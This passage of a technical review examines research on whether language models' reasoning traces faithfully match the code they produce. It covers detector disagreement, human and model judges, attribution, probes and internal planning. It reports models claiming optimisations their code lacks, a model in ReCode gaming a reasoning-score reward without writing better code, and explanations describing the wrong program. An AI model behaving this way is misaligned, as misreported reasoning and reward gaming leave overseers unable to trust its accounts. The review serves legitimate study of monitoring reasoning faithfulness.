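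The study's main score, "optimization faithfulness", depends only on the code, so its name is misleading for anyone interested in reasoning traces. An attempt qualifies if the program gives correct results and a search of its abstract syntax tree finds the optimisation the benchmark expects. A model could therefore plan a different optimisation, carry it out perfectly and still score zero. A model can also score well without writing any reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 55%, close to the 57% scored by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Lu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between this score and how much faster the programs ran, but that doesn't show whether the traces were faithful.

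The part of the study that does concern traces is a separate measurement of claim-without-doing, in which the reasoning commits to the expected optimisation and the final code does not apply it. Lu and colleagues first removed draft code from the traces and then counted only explicit commitments. This is a better way of finding intentions than the mention flag in *Décalage*, although it relies on model judgement to recognise a commitment. Two detectors then decided whether the final program contained the optimisation: a syntax-tree checker with a fixed rule for each pattern, and a judge model. The results for the nine reasoning models, from the lowest syntax-tree rate to the highest, were:

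| Model | Claim-without-doing, syntax tree | Claim-without-doing, judge model | Kappa | Committed | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 24.4% | 23.8% | 0.08 | 89.5% | 475 |
| r1-distill-qwen-32b | 26.1% | 7.4% | 0.13 | 89.7% | 418 |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 26.9% | 23.4% | 0.17 | 93.2% | 509 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 28.5% | 24.6% | 0.11 | 94.5% | 512 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 32.5% | 23.5% | 0.04 | 96.3% | 548 |
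| gemini-2.5-flash | 33.9% | 21.1% | 0.07 | 95.8% | 545 |
| r1-distill-llama-70b | 34.9% | 17.5% | 0.25 | 91.4% | 502 |
| gemini-3-flash | 36.5% | 27.8% | 0.11 | 95.1% | 425 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.9% | 18.0% | 0.18 | 89.8% | 511 |

Nearly every trace contains a commitment to the optimisation, so a commitment is only weak evidence that the program has it. For gemini-2.5-pro, about 528 of the 548 traces contain one. Even in the most favourable case for the traces, where the syntax-tree checker is right and none of the 20 remaining programs has the optimisation, the likelihood ratio of a commitment would be only about 1.1 (calculated here by taking the 32.5% as a share of the traces with a commitment).

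The prompts may also partly explain the high commitment rates. PatternBench has three kinds of prompt, and the most detailed kind names the exact optimisation to apply. Lu and colleagues do not say which kind produced these traces. If it was the most detailed kind, many commitments may just repeat the request.

Models often failed to apply an optimisation even when the prompt named it. Across 22 models, an average of 35.5% of attempts were correct and contained the expected optimisation when the prompt gave only the slow program, and 45.6% when it named the optimisation. This suggests that when a model claims an optimisation its code lacks, the rewrite was often too hard for it. Changes to a program's data structures had the lowest success rate, at 34% even when the prompt named the optimisation, because they require consistent edits in many places. Failed attempts and reasoning that hides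 what the model is doing both mislead a reader who relies on the trace, but they are different problems.

### Raw traces or summaries

Five of the nine models belong to Google's Gemini family, and Lu and colleagues do not say how they obtained those models' reasoning traces or whether the traces were raw. They probably used Google's API, in which case the Gemini rows compare code with summaries of the reasoning. The other four models have open weights, so their raw traces are available.

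All five Gemini models have higher commitment rates than all four open models. The Gemini models may plan more clearly, but summarizing their reasoning could also turn hesitant passages into firm statements of intent, which would inflate both their commitment rates and their claim-without-doing rates.

### Two detectors that flag different traces

The larger problem is the low kappa values, which mean that the two detectors hardly agree. The formula is:

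```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

The row for gemini-2.5-pro shows what a kappa of 0.04 means in practice. The syntax-tree checker flags 32.5% of the traces and the judge model flags 23.5%. If the two sets of flags had nothing to do with each other, both detectors would flag 0.325 × 0.235 = 7.6% of traces and neither would flag 0.675 × 0.765 = 51.6%. Chance agreement is the sum, 59.3%. Working backwards from the kappa gives an observed agreement of about 60.9%. In numbers of traces, assuming that all three figures refer to the same 548, the result is:

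| | Judge model flags it | Judge model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree checker flags it | 46 | 132 | 178 |
| Syntax-tree checker does not | 83 | 287 | 370 |
| Total | 129 | 419 | 548 |

About 46 traces have both flags, compared with about 42 expected by chance. The judge model flags 26% of the traces that the syntax-tree checker flags and 22% of those it clears, so knowing one verdict barely helps in guessing the other. These figures are calculated from the published row.

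With these two flag rates, kappa could have been as high as 0.78, so its low value is not just the harmless effect of almost every case getting the same label. If a quarter of the traces were real cases, two detectors that each caught 80% of them, wrongly flagged 10% of the others and made their errors independently would have a kappa of about 0.46. At least one of the PatternBench detectors must be much less accurate than that on this model's traces.

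Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the syntax-tree checker misses optimisations written in an unexpected form, which would help to explain why it gives the higher rate of claim-without-doing for every model. But these misses don't explain all of the disagreement between the detectors, because 83 of the judge model's 129 flags are outside the checker's 178, on programs in which the checker did find the optimisation. The judge may be applying a stricter standard there, for instance by rejecting a partial rewrite, or one of the detectors may be wrong.

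The disagreement between the two methods also makes any ranking of the models unreliable. QwQ-32B has the lowest rate of claim-without-doing when measured with syntax trees but the third highest when measured with the judge model. Qwen3-32B has the highest rate with syntax trees and the third lowest with the judge model.

Detectors also disagree outside programming. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three detectors on the same 10,276 traces from 12 open models answering exam-style questions. In every case, a hint in the prompt had moved the model to a wrong answer, and the detectors checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. Adding a panel of three judge models raised this to 82.6%, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by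 one method and seventh by another. Agreement (kappa) between the panel method and Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 0.06 to 0.42, depending on the type of hint.

The lowest value was for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, such as a remark that a professor favours some answer. For these hints, the panel method alone counted 883 traces as acknowledging the hint, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted 2. Young explains this as a difference in strictness, since the panel method accepted a mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. For gemini-2.5-pro on PatternBench, 132 traces were counted by only one method and 83 by only the other, so a simple difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement.

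Young sensibly recommends that researchers report the range of results from several detectors instead of a single figure, but for PatternBench the range can make the rate look more certain than it is. The two detectors flag 23.5% and 32.5% of the traces, but they mostly flag different traces. Only about 8% have both flags, and about 48% have at least one, so the true rate could lie well outside the reported range. Lu and colleagues call their figures exploratory and leave human validation of the checker to future work. The most useful traces for people to read would be the 215 or so that only one detector flagged, since those would show which detector is wrong and why.

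## Human and model judges of reasoning and code

Anyone who knows Python can see that `fmean(kept)` does the planned division, although the word and syntax searches missed it. The main reason to use a person or a language model as a judge is that they can recognise the same procedure under another name.

Judges have weaknesses that a parser does not, which may be part of why PatternBench's judge model agreed so little with its syntax-tree checker. They can favor fluent text and so confuse plausibility with faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. A judge who sees the reasoning and the program together may also interpret the plan to fit the program. If the plan for `average_valid` had been only "average the readings", a judge might decide that it meant skipping `None` after seeing code that does so, or counting `None` as zero after seeing code that does that. The judge could guard against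 this by writing down what the plan specifies before seeing the program. A shuffled baseline would also help by showing how often the judge reports a match with a program from another run.

In most studies that use judges, the judges assess whether the reasoning is a good solution to the task, not whether the code follows the reasoning.

### Sound reasoning with failing code

In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning and code from DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each model attempted 230 Python functions from the benchmark CoderEval and 111 feature requests from SWE-bench, which draws on real GitHub issues. Of the 1,023 resulting programs, 210 passed the tests. OpenAI withholds o1's raw reasoning, so the o1 text must be either a summary or steps that the model wrote in its answer.

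Four developers, each with over ten years' experience, sorted 262 of the failed cases by what was wrong with the reasoning. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82. Four students labelled the other 551 cases, with two students on each case and average kappas above 0.7.

The annotators traced 53.6% of the problems to the request and 40.1% to the reasoning. One request, for example, was to remove the path separator from the end of each string, but it did not specify what to do with two separators in a row. Among the faults in the reasoning, 59.7% were failures to grasp implicit requirements and 35.8% were misreadings of explicit ones, though the two categories are not clearly separated. In an example of an implicit requirement, the model's reasoning about writing a configuration file omits creating missing folders, which the request explicitly calls for.

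These categories all compare the reasoning with the task, not with the code.

Zhang and colleagues also judged the reasoning behind the passing programs. Adding up their counts for each model and benchmark gives this table:

| | Code passes | Code fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Flawed reasoning | 25 | 757 | 782 |
| Total | 210 | 813 | 1,023 |

The code failed in 56 of the 241 cases with sound reasoning (23.2%). The paper and the abstract of the journal version of *Are They All Good?* (2026) both give 18.5%, but the published counts don't support that figure. The code passed in 25 of the 782 cases with flawed reasoning (3.2%). Those 25 cases are 11.9% of the passing programs.

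The rate differs greatly between the benchmarks. Sound reasoning came with failing code in only 12 of 182 cases on CoderEval (6.6%), compared with 44 of 59 on SWE-bench (74.6%). SWE-bench tasks often need coordinated changes to several functions or files, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. The SWE-bench rate is probably the better guide for reading a model's reasoning about a real codebase, though it comes from only 59 cases and from models that are now old.

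The labels may depend too much on the test results. The annotators saw the reference solution and the error messages when they judged the failed cases. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they labeled the reasoning sound for all 70 passing programs and flawed for all 160 failing ones. Hindsight seems a likely explanation, because someone who knows that a program failed will tend to find a fault in the reasoning. The high kappas don't rule this out, since every annotator had the same information. If hindsight did affect the labels, sound reasoning came with failing code more often than the table shows.

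### Why correctness cannot stand in for alignment

Even with perfect labels, the table would not show how often the code followed the reasoning. Each combination can include programs that follow their reasoning and programs that don't, as variations on `average_valid` show:

| Reasoning and result | Code that follows the reasoning | Code that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | Carries out the plan | Solves the task by another method |
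| Sound, fails | Carries out every step but lacks an import that the plan did not mention | Divides by the length of the list instead of the planned count of valid readings |
| Flawed, passes | Divides by the length of the list, as planned, and no test includes `None` | Silently corrects the planned divisor |
| Flawed, fails | Repeats the plan's mistake | Makes a different mistake |

Zhang and colleagues think the 56 programs with sound reasoning failed mainly because the models did not follow their own steps, and the 25 programs with flawed reasoning passed because the models used their own knowledge to correct it. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not count how many cases fit them, or how many of the 757 failing programs with flawed reasoning followed that reasoning.

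The researchers then had the models repair faulty reasoning and write the code again. Even when the models had a detailed description of the fault, their new code passed on at most 7.4% of tasks. Either the rewritten reasoning was still faulty or better reasoning did not lead to better code, and the pass rates alone can't show which.

### Ratings by 21 participants

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, recruited 21 graduate students to rate the reasoning of six models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems that use common libraries. Raw traces are long and hard to read, so the researchers prompted every model to set out its reasoning in labelled steps, an average of 6.3 per task, and the students rated those steps instead.

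Three students rated each piece of reasoning on three dimensions:

- **Efficiency:** whether each step helps to solve the problem.
- **Logical consistency:** whether each step follows from the earlier ones.
- **Completeness:** whether the reasoning covers every requirement of the task, along with unusual inputs and other edge cases.

The students agreed closely. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical ratings and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93 for both efficiency and logical consistency and 0.86 for completeness. These values are for the average of three raters. For a single rater, the completeness value would be about 0.68 by the standard conversion.

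All three dimensions measure the quality of the reasoning, not its match to the code. The students' files contained the task and the reasoning but no program. Xue and colleagues define even the fault category "Claim-Implementation Mismatch" as a conflict between a claim and later steps of the reasoning. Their example is a plan to draw vertical lines on a chart that needs horizontal ones, which conflicts with the task rather than with code.

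Incompleteness was the most common problem, affecting 44.5% of the 600 pieces of reasoning. It included neglecting edge cases (about 32% of the 600), stopping partway, and leaving out a stated requirement. Less common faults included repetition, switching back and forth between options, and gaps in the logic.

The standard for completeness was demanding. In one example, reasoning about the correlation between scores and grades loses marks for not considering missing columns or non-numeric scores, neither of which the task mentions. But the study also counts adding considerations beyond the task as an efficiency fault. How common incompleteness appears to be therefore depends partly on which considerations a rater thinks the task requires.

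Incomplete reasoning limits what a reader can predict. For example, if a plan doesn't mention empty files, the reader can't tell from it how the program will handle them. But incomplete reasoning was only a weak sign that the program would fail. The correlation between completeness and failure was -0.22 on hard tasks and -0.10 on the others.

Xue and colleagues also had the models redo tasks they had solved, but with fewer reasoning steps. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm on ordinary tasks, but most models failed hard tasks after a 10% cut. In one case, a cut from seven steps to four removed the steps for reading and writing files, and the new program failed. These results are consistent with the programs depending on the stated reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Each model had originally solved only two to five hard tasks, and the study did not repeat runs at the original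 length to show how many would have failed by chance.

### Model judges and the mismatched cases

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so researchers also use model judges. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their three models could detect flawed reasoning. On CoderEval, DeepSeek-R1 detected 8.75% of the flawed cases, Gemini 2.34% and o1 0.61%. Each model was apparently judging its own work, because the percentages match counts out of its own failed programs (1 of 164 for o1). Detection rose to between 29% and 44% when one model defended the reasoning, another challenged it and a third decided.

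These results are hard to interpret because precision never exceeded 21%, while flagging cases at random would have achieved about 75%. Precision is normally the share of flagged cases that are flawed, and about three quarters of all the reasoning was flawed. A flag may have counted as correct only if the judge named the right fault, which would also make the detection rates look worse.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use a judging prompt that covers both the quality of the reasoning and its match to the code. The judge model receives the problem, the reasoning and the program, and gives one of three answers:

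- **Yes** if the reasoning is flawed and the code implements it.
- **No** if the reasoning is sound and the code implements it.
- **None** in all other cases, mainly when the code does not implement the reasoning.

Both the original plan and program for `average_valid` and a program that silently corrects a bad plan should get "None", so the label mixes two different kinds of mismatch. The prompt also puts the explanation on the line after the answer, so writing the explanation can't improve the answer.

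Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort solutions into these three groups. The solutions were 44,000 attempts at programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with 50 attempts per problem. The researchers set aside the mismatched cases because they wanted to know whether good reasoning goes with correct code. Subtracting the rest from the total gives 10,854 such cases, or 24.7%. This is the figure that bears most directly on alignment, but the study does not report how many of those programs passed. The remaining cases were:

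| Judge's verdict | Code passes | Code fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning that the code implements | 3,133 | 8,376 | 11,509 |
| Flawed reasoning that the code implements | 5,051 | 16,586 | 21,637 |

Fan and colleagues found a small difference in correctness. The code passed 27.2% of the time when GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning sound and 23.3% of the time when it judged the reasoning flawed. They stress that the link is highly significant (*p* = 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵), but with 33,146 cases even a small difference is significant. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used human annotators, the rates were 76.8% and 3.2%. A verdict of sound reasoning has a likelihood ratio for passing code of about 1.1 when it comes from GPT-4o-mini and 12.8 when it comes from the human annotators. The studies differed in their models and tasks, and also in the information available to the judges,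 since GPT-4o-mini's prompt did not include the test results.

The judge's verdicts are also hard to reconcile with the test results. Code that faithfully implements a correct and robust method should usually pass, yet 72.8% of the programs the judge described this way failed. Some may have been too slow or missed an import, but that seems unlikely to explain such a high failure rate. The judge probably accepted many plans that would not work, or overlooked places where the code departed from them.

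Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, matched their final labels in 91% of cases. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini judges much as people do, but it is weaker evidence that either can tell a working plan from a convincing one by reading it.

People also checked a second set of verdicts, which Fan and colleagues used to build a test of 219 pairs of better and worse reasoning. GPT-4o first removed cases where it found that the code did not implement the reasoning, and then two of the researchers reviewed the rest, with a kappa of 0.77. Because that figure covers soundness and alignment together, and only the cases left after GPT-4o's filtering, it doesn't show how well people agree on what counts as a mismatch. GPT-4-Turbo picked the better reasoning in 63.7% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 66.9%, where guessing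 would give 50%, though newer models may do better.

### Rewarding good reasoning in training

ReCode is mainly a training method, in which a smaller judge, called a reward model, scores the reasoning. To make its training data, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote reasoning for coding problems, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws. From pairs of these versions, the reward model learned to give the better one a higher score. Fan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter code model with this reward:

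```
reward = correct format + passes all tests
         + (passes all tests × reasoning score)
```

The first two terms are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. If a program fails any test, the reasoning score does not count.

ReCode training raised the model's average score on the coding benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% when the reward covered only format and tests. In one example, the model trained without the reasoning score did not account for negative numbers when checking for perfect squares, while the ReCode model did so from the start.

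When the researchers rewarded failing programs for their reasoning too, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on the coding problems stalled. The model had learned to write higher-scoring reasoning without writing better programs, which is direct evidence that a model judge can reward qualities of the text that don't improve the code.

The reward model may also favour a particular style. To check for this, Fan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write half of the training data. The reward model's accuracy on the 219 pairs fell from 62.6% to 55.3%. They suggest that mixing text from two models made the differences in quality harder to learn. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also wrote the reasoning in the test pairs, so a reward model trained only on its text may have had an advantage because the style was the same.

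Fan and colleagues' reward model scores the reasoning without access to the code. Contrary to their claim, withholding this score from failing programs therefore does not enforce consistency between reasoning and solution. If a program passes by a method that is absent from its reasoning, well-written reasoning still earns the full score. The results show that the trained model writes more correct programs, but not that these programs follow its reasoning more closely.

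### Deciding whether to fix the plan or the code

*CollabCoder* (Doan, Phung and colleagues, 2026) debugs programs partly by judging whether the code matches its plan. When a program fails its tests, a language model writes three analyses. The first looks for errors in the plan, the second looks for errors in the code assuming the plan is right, and the third checks whether the code carries out the plan. The model then rates how strongly each analysis supports revising the plan or the code, and how well that choice fits the other two analyses. For each option, the system multiplies the two ratings from each analysis and adds the results, weighted 0.4 for the plan analysis and 0.3 for each of the others. It chooses the option with the higher total.

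This separation is useful because the same failed test can require different repairs. If the plan for `average_valid` is right but the code uses the wrong divisor, only the code needs to change. If the plan has the wrong divisor, code that follows the plan will keep failing.

When Doan and colleagues replaced this procedure with one that always revised the code, average scores on simpler coding benchmarks fell by 4.2 percentage points for one model and 4.6 for another. This drop supports diagnosing failures before fixing them, but doesn't show what the alignment analysis contributes, because the change removed all three analyses at once.

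The diagnoses also varied widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, the system revised the plan 231 times and the code 59 times with GPT-4o mini, but the plan 80 times and the code 169 times with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each model wrote the plans and programs that it diagnosed, so GPT-4o mini may have written worse plans or may simply have been more likely to attribute failures to them. Doan and colleagues report no human check of the diagnoses that could show which explanation is correct.

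## Tracing influence inside the model

A judge can decide whether a program matches its plan, but not whether the model used the plan to write the program. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a code token, are an attempt to measure this. Take a correct version of the running example:

```python
def average_valid(readings):
    kept = [r for r in readings if r is not None]
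    if not kept:
        return 0.0
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The last `kept` matters most, because replacing it with `readings` would bring back the wrong divisor. An attribution score could give some evidence of whether step 3 of the plan, "divide the sum by the count of valid readings", led the model to write `kept` there.

### Attention, gradients and deletion

Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain. A language model processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For each new token, a head mixes information from the earlier positions in the text, using weights that add up to 1. A weight of 0.4 on the word "valid" in step 3 doesn't establish that the model relied heavily on that word, because the weight doesn't show what information the head took from that position or whether later layers used it. Each position also accumulates information from the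 text before it, so a head that puts a large weight on the full stop after step 3 could be using information from the whole sentence.

A gradient measures how much the log-probability of the code token would change if the numbers that represent a reasoning token changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all earlier tokens, so this method also takes little compute. However, gradients can miss the effect of a larger change, such as removing a sentence. If two sentences in a trace specify the count of valid readings, the model may give `kept` a probability so close to 1 that small changes to either sentence barely affect it. Both gradients will then be close to zero, even if the model would have written something else without the two sentences.

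Deletion is more direct. It removes a step from the trace, keeps everything else the same, and measures how far the log-probability of the code token falls:

```
influence of step s on code token y
  = log P(y | request, full trace, earlier code)
  - log P(y | request, trace without s, earlier code)
```

The following probabilities are invented to show the calculation, which uses natural logarithms:

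| Trace | P of the last `kept` | Influence | P of `0.0` | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.90 | | 0.96 | |
| Without step 1 (drop the `None` values) | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Without step 2 (return 0.0 if nothing is left) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.16 |
| Without step 3 (divide by the count of valid readings) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Step 2 raised the probability of `0.0` by a factor of 3.2, and step 3 raised the probability of the last `kept` by a factor of 1.5. Removing step 1 barely changed the probability of either token because the earlier code stayed in place, including the line that defines `kept` and drops the `None` values. Any influence of step 1 would show up in the tokens of that line. Adding a step's scores over every token in the program would include this influence, since the total is the change in the log-probability of the whole program.

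Even the total shows only how likely the original program becomes, not what the model would write instead. Deletion, like gradients, can also miss the influence of repeated content, because removing one of two equivalent sentences may change nothing. Deleting a step may also leave a trace unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case part of the fall in probability comes from the odd text and not from the missing step.

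### Copied names

Models readily reuse names that appear earlier in the text, and this can produce high scores that have little to do with how the program works. Suppose the trace also contains the sentence "I'll call the filtered list `kept`." The probability that the function body starts with `kept` is 0.85 with that sentence and 0.10 without it. The influence is 2.14, almost twice the highest value in the table. But without the sentence, the model might write `valid = [...]` and use that name throughout, and the program would behave the same way.

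Copying can make a program appear to follow a step that it violates. The original faulty program ends in `len(readings)`, and step 3 contains the words "valid readings". If the model copies "readings" from step 3, that step will get a high attribution score for the token that makes the divisor wrong. Attribution measures whether a sentence contributed to a token, so a high score doesn't show that the program does what the sentence says.

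One way to reduce the problem is to compare two tokens that would make the program behave differently:

```
contrast = log [P(kept) / P(readings)] with the step
         - log [P(kept) / P(readings)] without the step
```

If step 3 raises the probability of `kept` from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers that of `readings` from 0.35 to 0.05, the contrast is 2.89 - 0.54 = 2.35. A positive value means the step made the right divisor more likely relative to the wrong one. If a sentence only chooses a name, the comparison should be between programs that use the same name in different ways.

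### CodeQ and the smallest sufficient context

Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, approach the question from the other direction. Instead of removing text from a full context, their framework, CodeQ, starts with nothing and adds tokens until the model makes the same prediction. The method is called greedy rationalisation, and the set of tokens it finds is the rationale:

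```
start with an empty rationale R
repeat:
    add the context token that gives the target token
    the highest probability when combined with R
until the target is the model's most likely next token
```

In one example, the rationale for the Python keyword `else` consisted of "Python", "if", "If", a line break, "self", "context" and "=". An `if` is an obvious reason to expect an `else`, but the other tokens are harder to interpret.

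A rationale is enough to produce the prediction, but other sets of tokens might be too. Because the method adds one token at a time, it can also miss two tokens that matter only in combination. Most models behave erratically when given a few scattered tokens instead of normal text, so Khati and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on inputs with tokens randomly left out, which means CodeQ's explanations are about the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

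CodeQ then groups the tokens into concepts, using a syntax tree for code and parts of speech for ordinary language. For example, `if` becomes a conditional and "list" a noun. It then produces a table of how strongly each kind of token influences each other kind. The researchers made such tables for codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters that completes Python code, using four sets of 100 prompts and 30 samples per prompt. The prompts contained different combinations of a function's signature, docstring and partial body. A second model, BART-large, wrote tests for 1,000 Java methods.

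Khati and colleagues conclude that codeparrot-small relies much more on shallow syntax than on program logic. For the prompts with a signature and partial body, for example, punctuation appeared in rationales about 36,600 times on average, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. But these counts don't establish that the model neglects loops, because Python code contains far more punctuation than loops and the researchers didn't adjust for this. When loop tokens did appear in a rationale, they also had a higher median probability score than punctuation (0.092 versus 0.058).

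The researchers also argue that grouping tokens into concepts reveals a real pattern, because it cut the entropy of the rationales (a measure of their unpredictability) by "over 50%". The actual reductions for the four sets of prompts were 46.4%, 52.2%, 52.2% and 49.9%. Putting items into fewer groups never increases entropy and usually lowers it, even when the groups are arbitrary. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the reduction comes from the choice of concepts.

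### What people made of the rationales

Khati and colleagues also surveyed 15 researchers and 22 students, asking them to mark the tokens they thought were responsible for selected parts of the output in five Python completions and five Java tests. The team compared the marked tokens with CodeQ's rationales using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.074 for the completions and 0.306 for the tests. Two sets of ten tokens with a similarity of about 0.074 would share only one or two tokens.

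When the participants then saw CodeQ's explanations, 53.6% agreed with those for code completion and 62% with those for test generation. 84% said the general idea would help them interpret a model's output, but only 52% found the diagrams for code completion easy to read.

The low overlap is weak evidence about the quality of CodeQ's explanations. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people's views about an explanation measure its plausibility, and a model may well use tokens that no programmer would consider. Eight of the ten outputs also contained errors, so the participants had to explain decisions they probably would not have made. The study did not compare CodeQ with another explanation method.

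### TokenScope and the step to reasoning traces

TokenScope (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) is an open-source tool that lets a user examine these decisions while a model is writing. For each token, it displays the probability, the main alternatives and the attention weights. It can also combine these figures by expression, statement, line or block of Python code. One of its measures, attention mass, is meant to be the average attention a token receives from all later tokens. However, the published formula divides by the same number for every token, even though tokens near the end have fewer tokens after them. On a long trace, this would make late reasoning steps look less important than early ones.

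TokenScope's most useful addition for studying traces is probably branching, which lets the user replace any generated token and have the model continue from there. In the paper's example, replacing `return` with `print` in a sorting function starts a new branch beside the original. A user could also edit a reasoning trace this way, for example by changing the planned divisor, to run the direct test of causal influence described earlier. Attention weights only suggest where to look, and Esmaeili and Fard call attention alone an incomplete proxy for how a model makes decisions.

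Neither study applied its methods to reasoning traces. CodeQ used prompts and the code written so far, and TokenScope's demonstrations start from the single line `def sort(l):`. The CodeQ prompts most like a trace contain only a docstring, so ordinary language has to guide the code. With these prompts, nouns influenced return statements slightly more than with prompts that contained a signature and partial body (0.149 against 0.113). But a trace is longer than a docstring, contains rejected ideas and is written by the model rather than a person.

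Greedy rationalisation also requires a lot of computation, because it tests every remaining token each time it adds one. Finding a 20-token rationale in a 5,000-token trace would take about 100,000 runs of the model for a single code token. Testing whole sentences would take far fewer runs and suit the question better, since a plan consists of statements rather than isolated words.

### Correct hidden states and wrong explanations

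Attribution connects one piece of visible text to another. Researchers can also examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each token and passes from layer to layer. They often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden states. Even if a probe can identify a program's algorithm from the hidden states at an explanation's tokens, the explanation isn't necessarily about that algorithm.

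The experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, published at a workshop of the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, shows why this doesn't follow. Their models received a finished program, explained it in prose and then stated its properties in fixed labels. The classifier mentioned earlier, which the paper calls a "consistency head", averaged the hidden states over the explanation and tried to predict 12 verified properties, such as the type of algorithm and whether the function changes its input. The training objective combined the usual prediction of the next token with the accuracy of this head:

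```
total loss = next-token loss + weight × consistency loss
```

The head's accuracy, or "coupling", is the 98.6% given earlier. In a later version of the experiment with a standard tokenizer, the models also produced about 98% of the fixed labels correctly, but their prose described other programs. One explanation of a Caesar cipher, which encrypts text by shifting each letter, was about finding the longest palindrome in a string, and another, of a test for prime numbers, described binary search.

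Both results are possible because the hidden state at each word of the explanation depends on all the earlier text, including the program. While the model writes about palindromes, its hidden states can still encode that the program is a cipher. The consistency head uses that information, but the choice of the next word can depend on other parts of the same hidden state. Only the next-token loss, not the consistency loss, depends on which words the model writes, and it rewarded the model for imitating the deliberately mismatched explanations in its training data. Increasing the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000 did not change the quality of the prose.

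Ananthula and Kumarappan say that limited model capacity does not explain the gap, because a pretrained GPT-2 did no better than a GPT-2 of the same design that they trained from scratch on the same task. Both had 124 million parameters, however, so the comparison rules out a lack of pretraining as the cause but does not test larger models. The baseline of 28.6% coupling without the consistency loss is also hard to interpret. In the study's experiment on the board game Go, the head was not trained in this condition. If the same was true for code, the head would have done badly whatever the hidden states contained. A head trained on randomly assigned labels reached 56%.

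The study also tested whether hidden states affect what a model writes, but only on an artificial task with eight possible answers. The researchers ran a two-layer model on one example and replaced its hidden states for the explanation with those from another example. Replacing the states after the first layer switched the model's answer to the other example's answer in 73% to 89% of cases for models trained with the consistency loss, and in 31% for a model trained without it. So hidden states for an explanation can influence an answer, but the experiment did not involve code and doesn't show that the explanation's words had the same influence.

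*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out that a probe may be able to recover an answer that the model's own remaining layers cannot. If a probe found the right divisor in the hidden states over a trace, that result alone would not show whether the trace mentioned the divisor or whether the model used it when writing the code.

### Attribution graphs of code

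He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, try to trace the model's computation itself. They break part of each layer into features, patterns of activity that ideally each stand for one concept. For each line of code, they then draw a graph that links the earlier tokens, the active features and the model's next output. Each link is weighted by how much one item contributes to the other.

To test whether the shape of the graph reveals mistakes, the researchers trained a classifier on measurements such as the number of active features and how densely they are connected. They used code that Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, wrote for basic programming tasks. The classifier's AUROC was 79.9% for Python, 72.2% for C++ and 68.1% for Java. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing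 would score 50%. Measures of the model's confidence in its output scored about 51% for Python.

This is a real improvement, but the classifier is still not accurate enough to rely on. To catch 95% of the faulty Python lines, it would also flag 78% of the correct ones. Classifiers trained on Java or C++ scored only 55.4% and 53.2% on Python, which gives little support to He and colleagues' claim that signs of error are universal. GPT-4o also labeled the lines by reading them, so the classifier may partly predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual errors.

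In one case study, the model wrote `high = mid` in a binary search, which can cause an endless loop. Suppressing one feature made it write `high = mid - 1` instead. This is evidence that the feature causally influenced that line, but one success doesn't show how often the technique works.

The study did not involve reasoning traces. In principle, the same graphs could link a sentence of a plan to a line of code. However, they hold the model's attention fixed, so a graph could show how information from step 3 led to `kept` but not why the model attended to step 3.

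### Planning code before writing it

A model's internal state may also determine the program before any of it appears in the text. If this happens before the trace begins, the trace could be post-hoc reasoning, even if it closely matches the code.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for internal plans in Gemma-2-2B on 60 basic Python tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it met two conditions:

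- The feature promotes a token that the model writes only later.
- Suppressing the feature early on changes the next token and at least one other token along the way, and removes the later token from the output.

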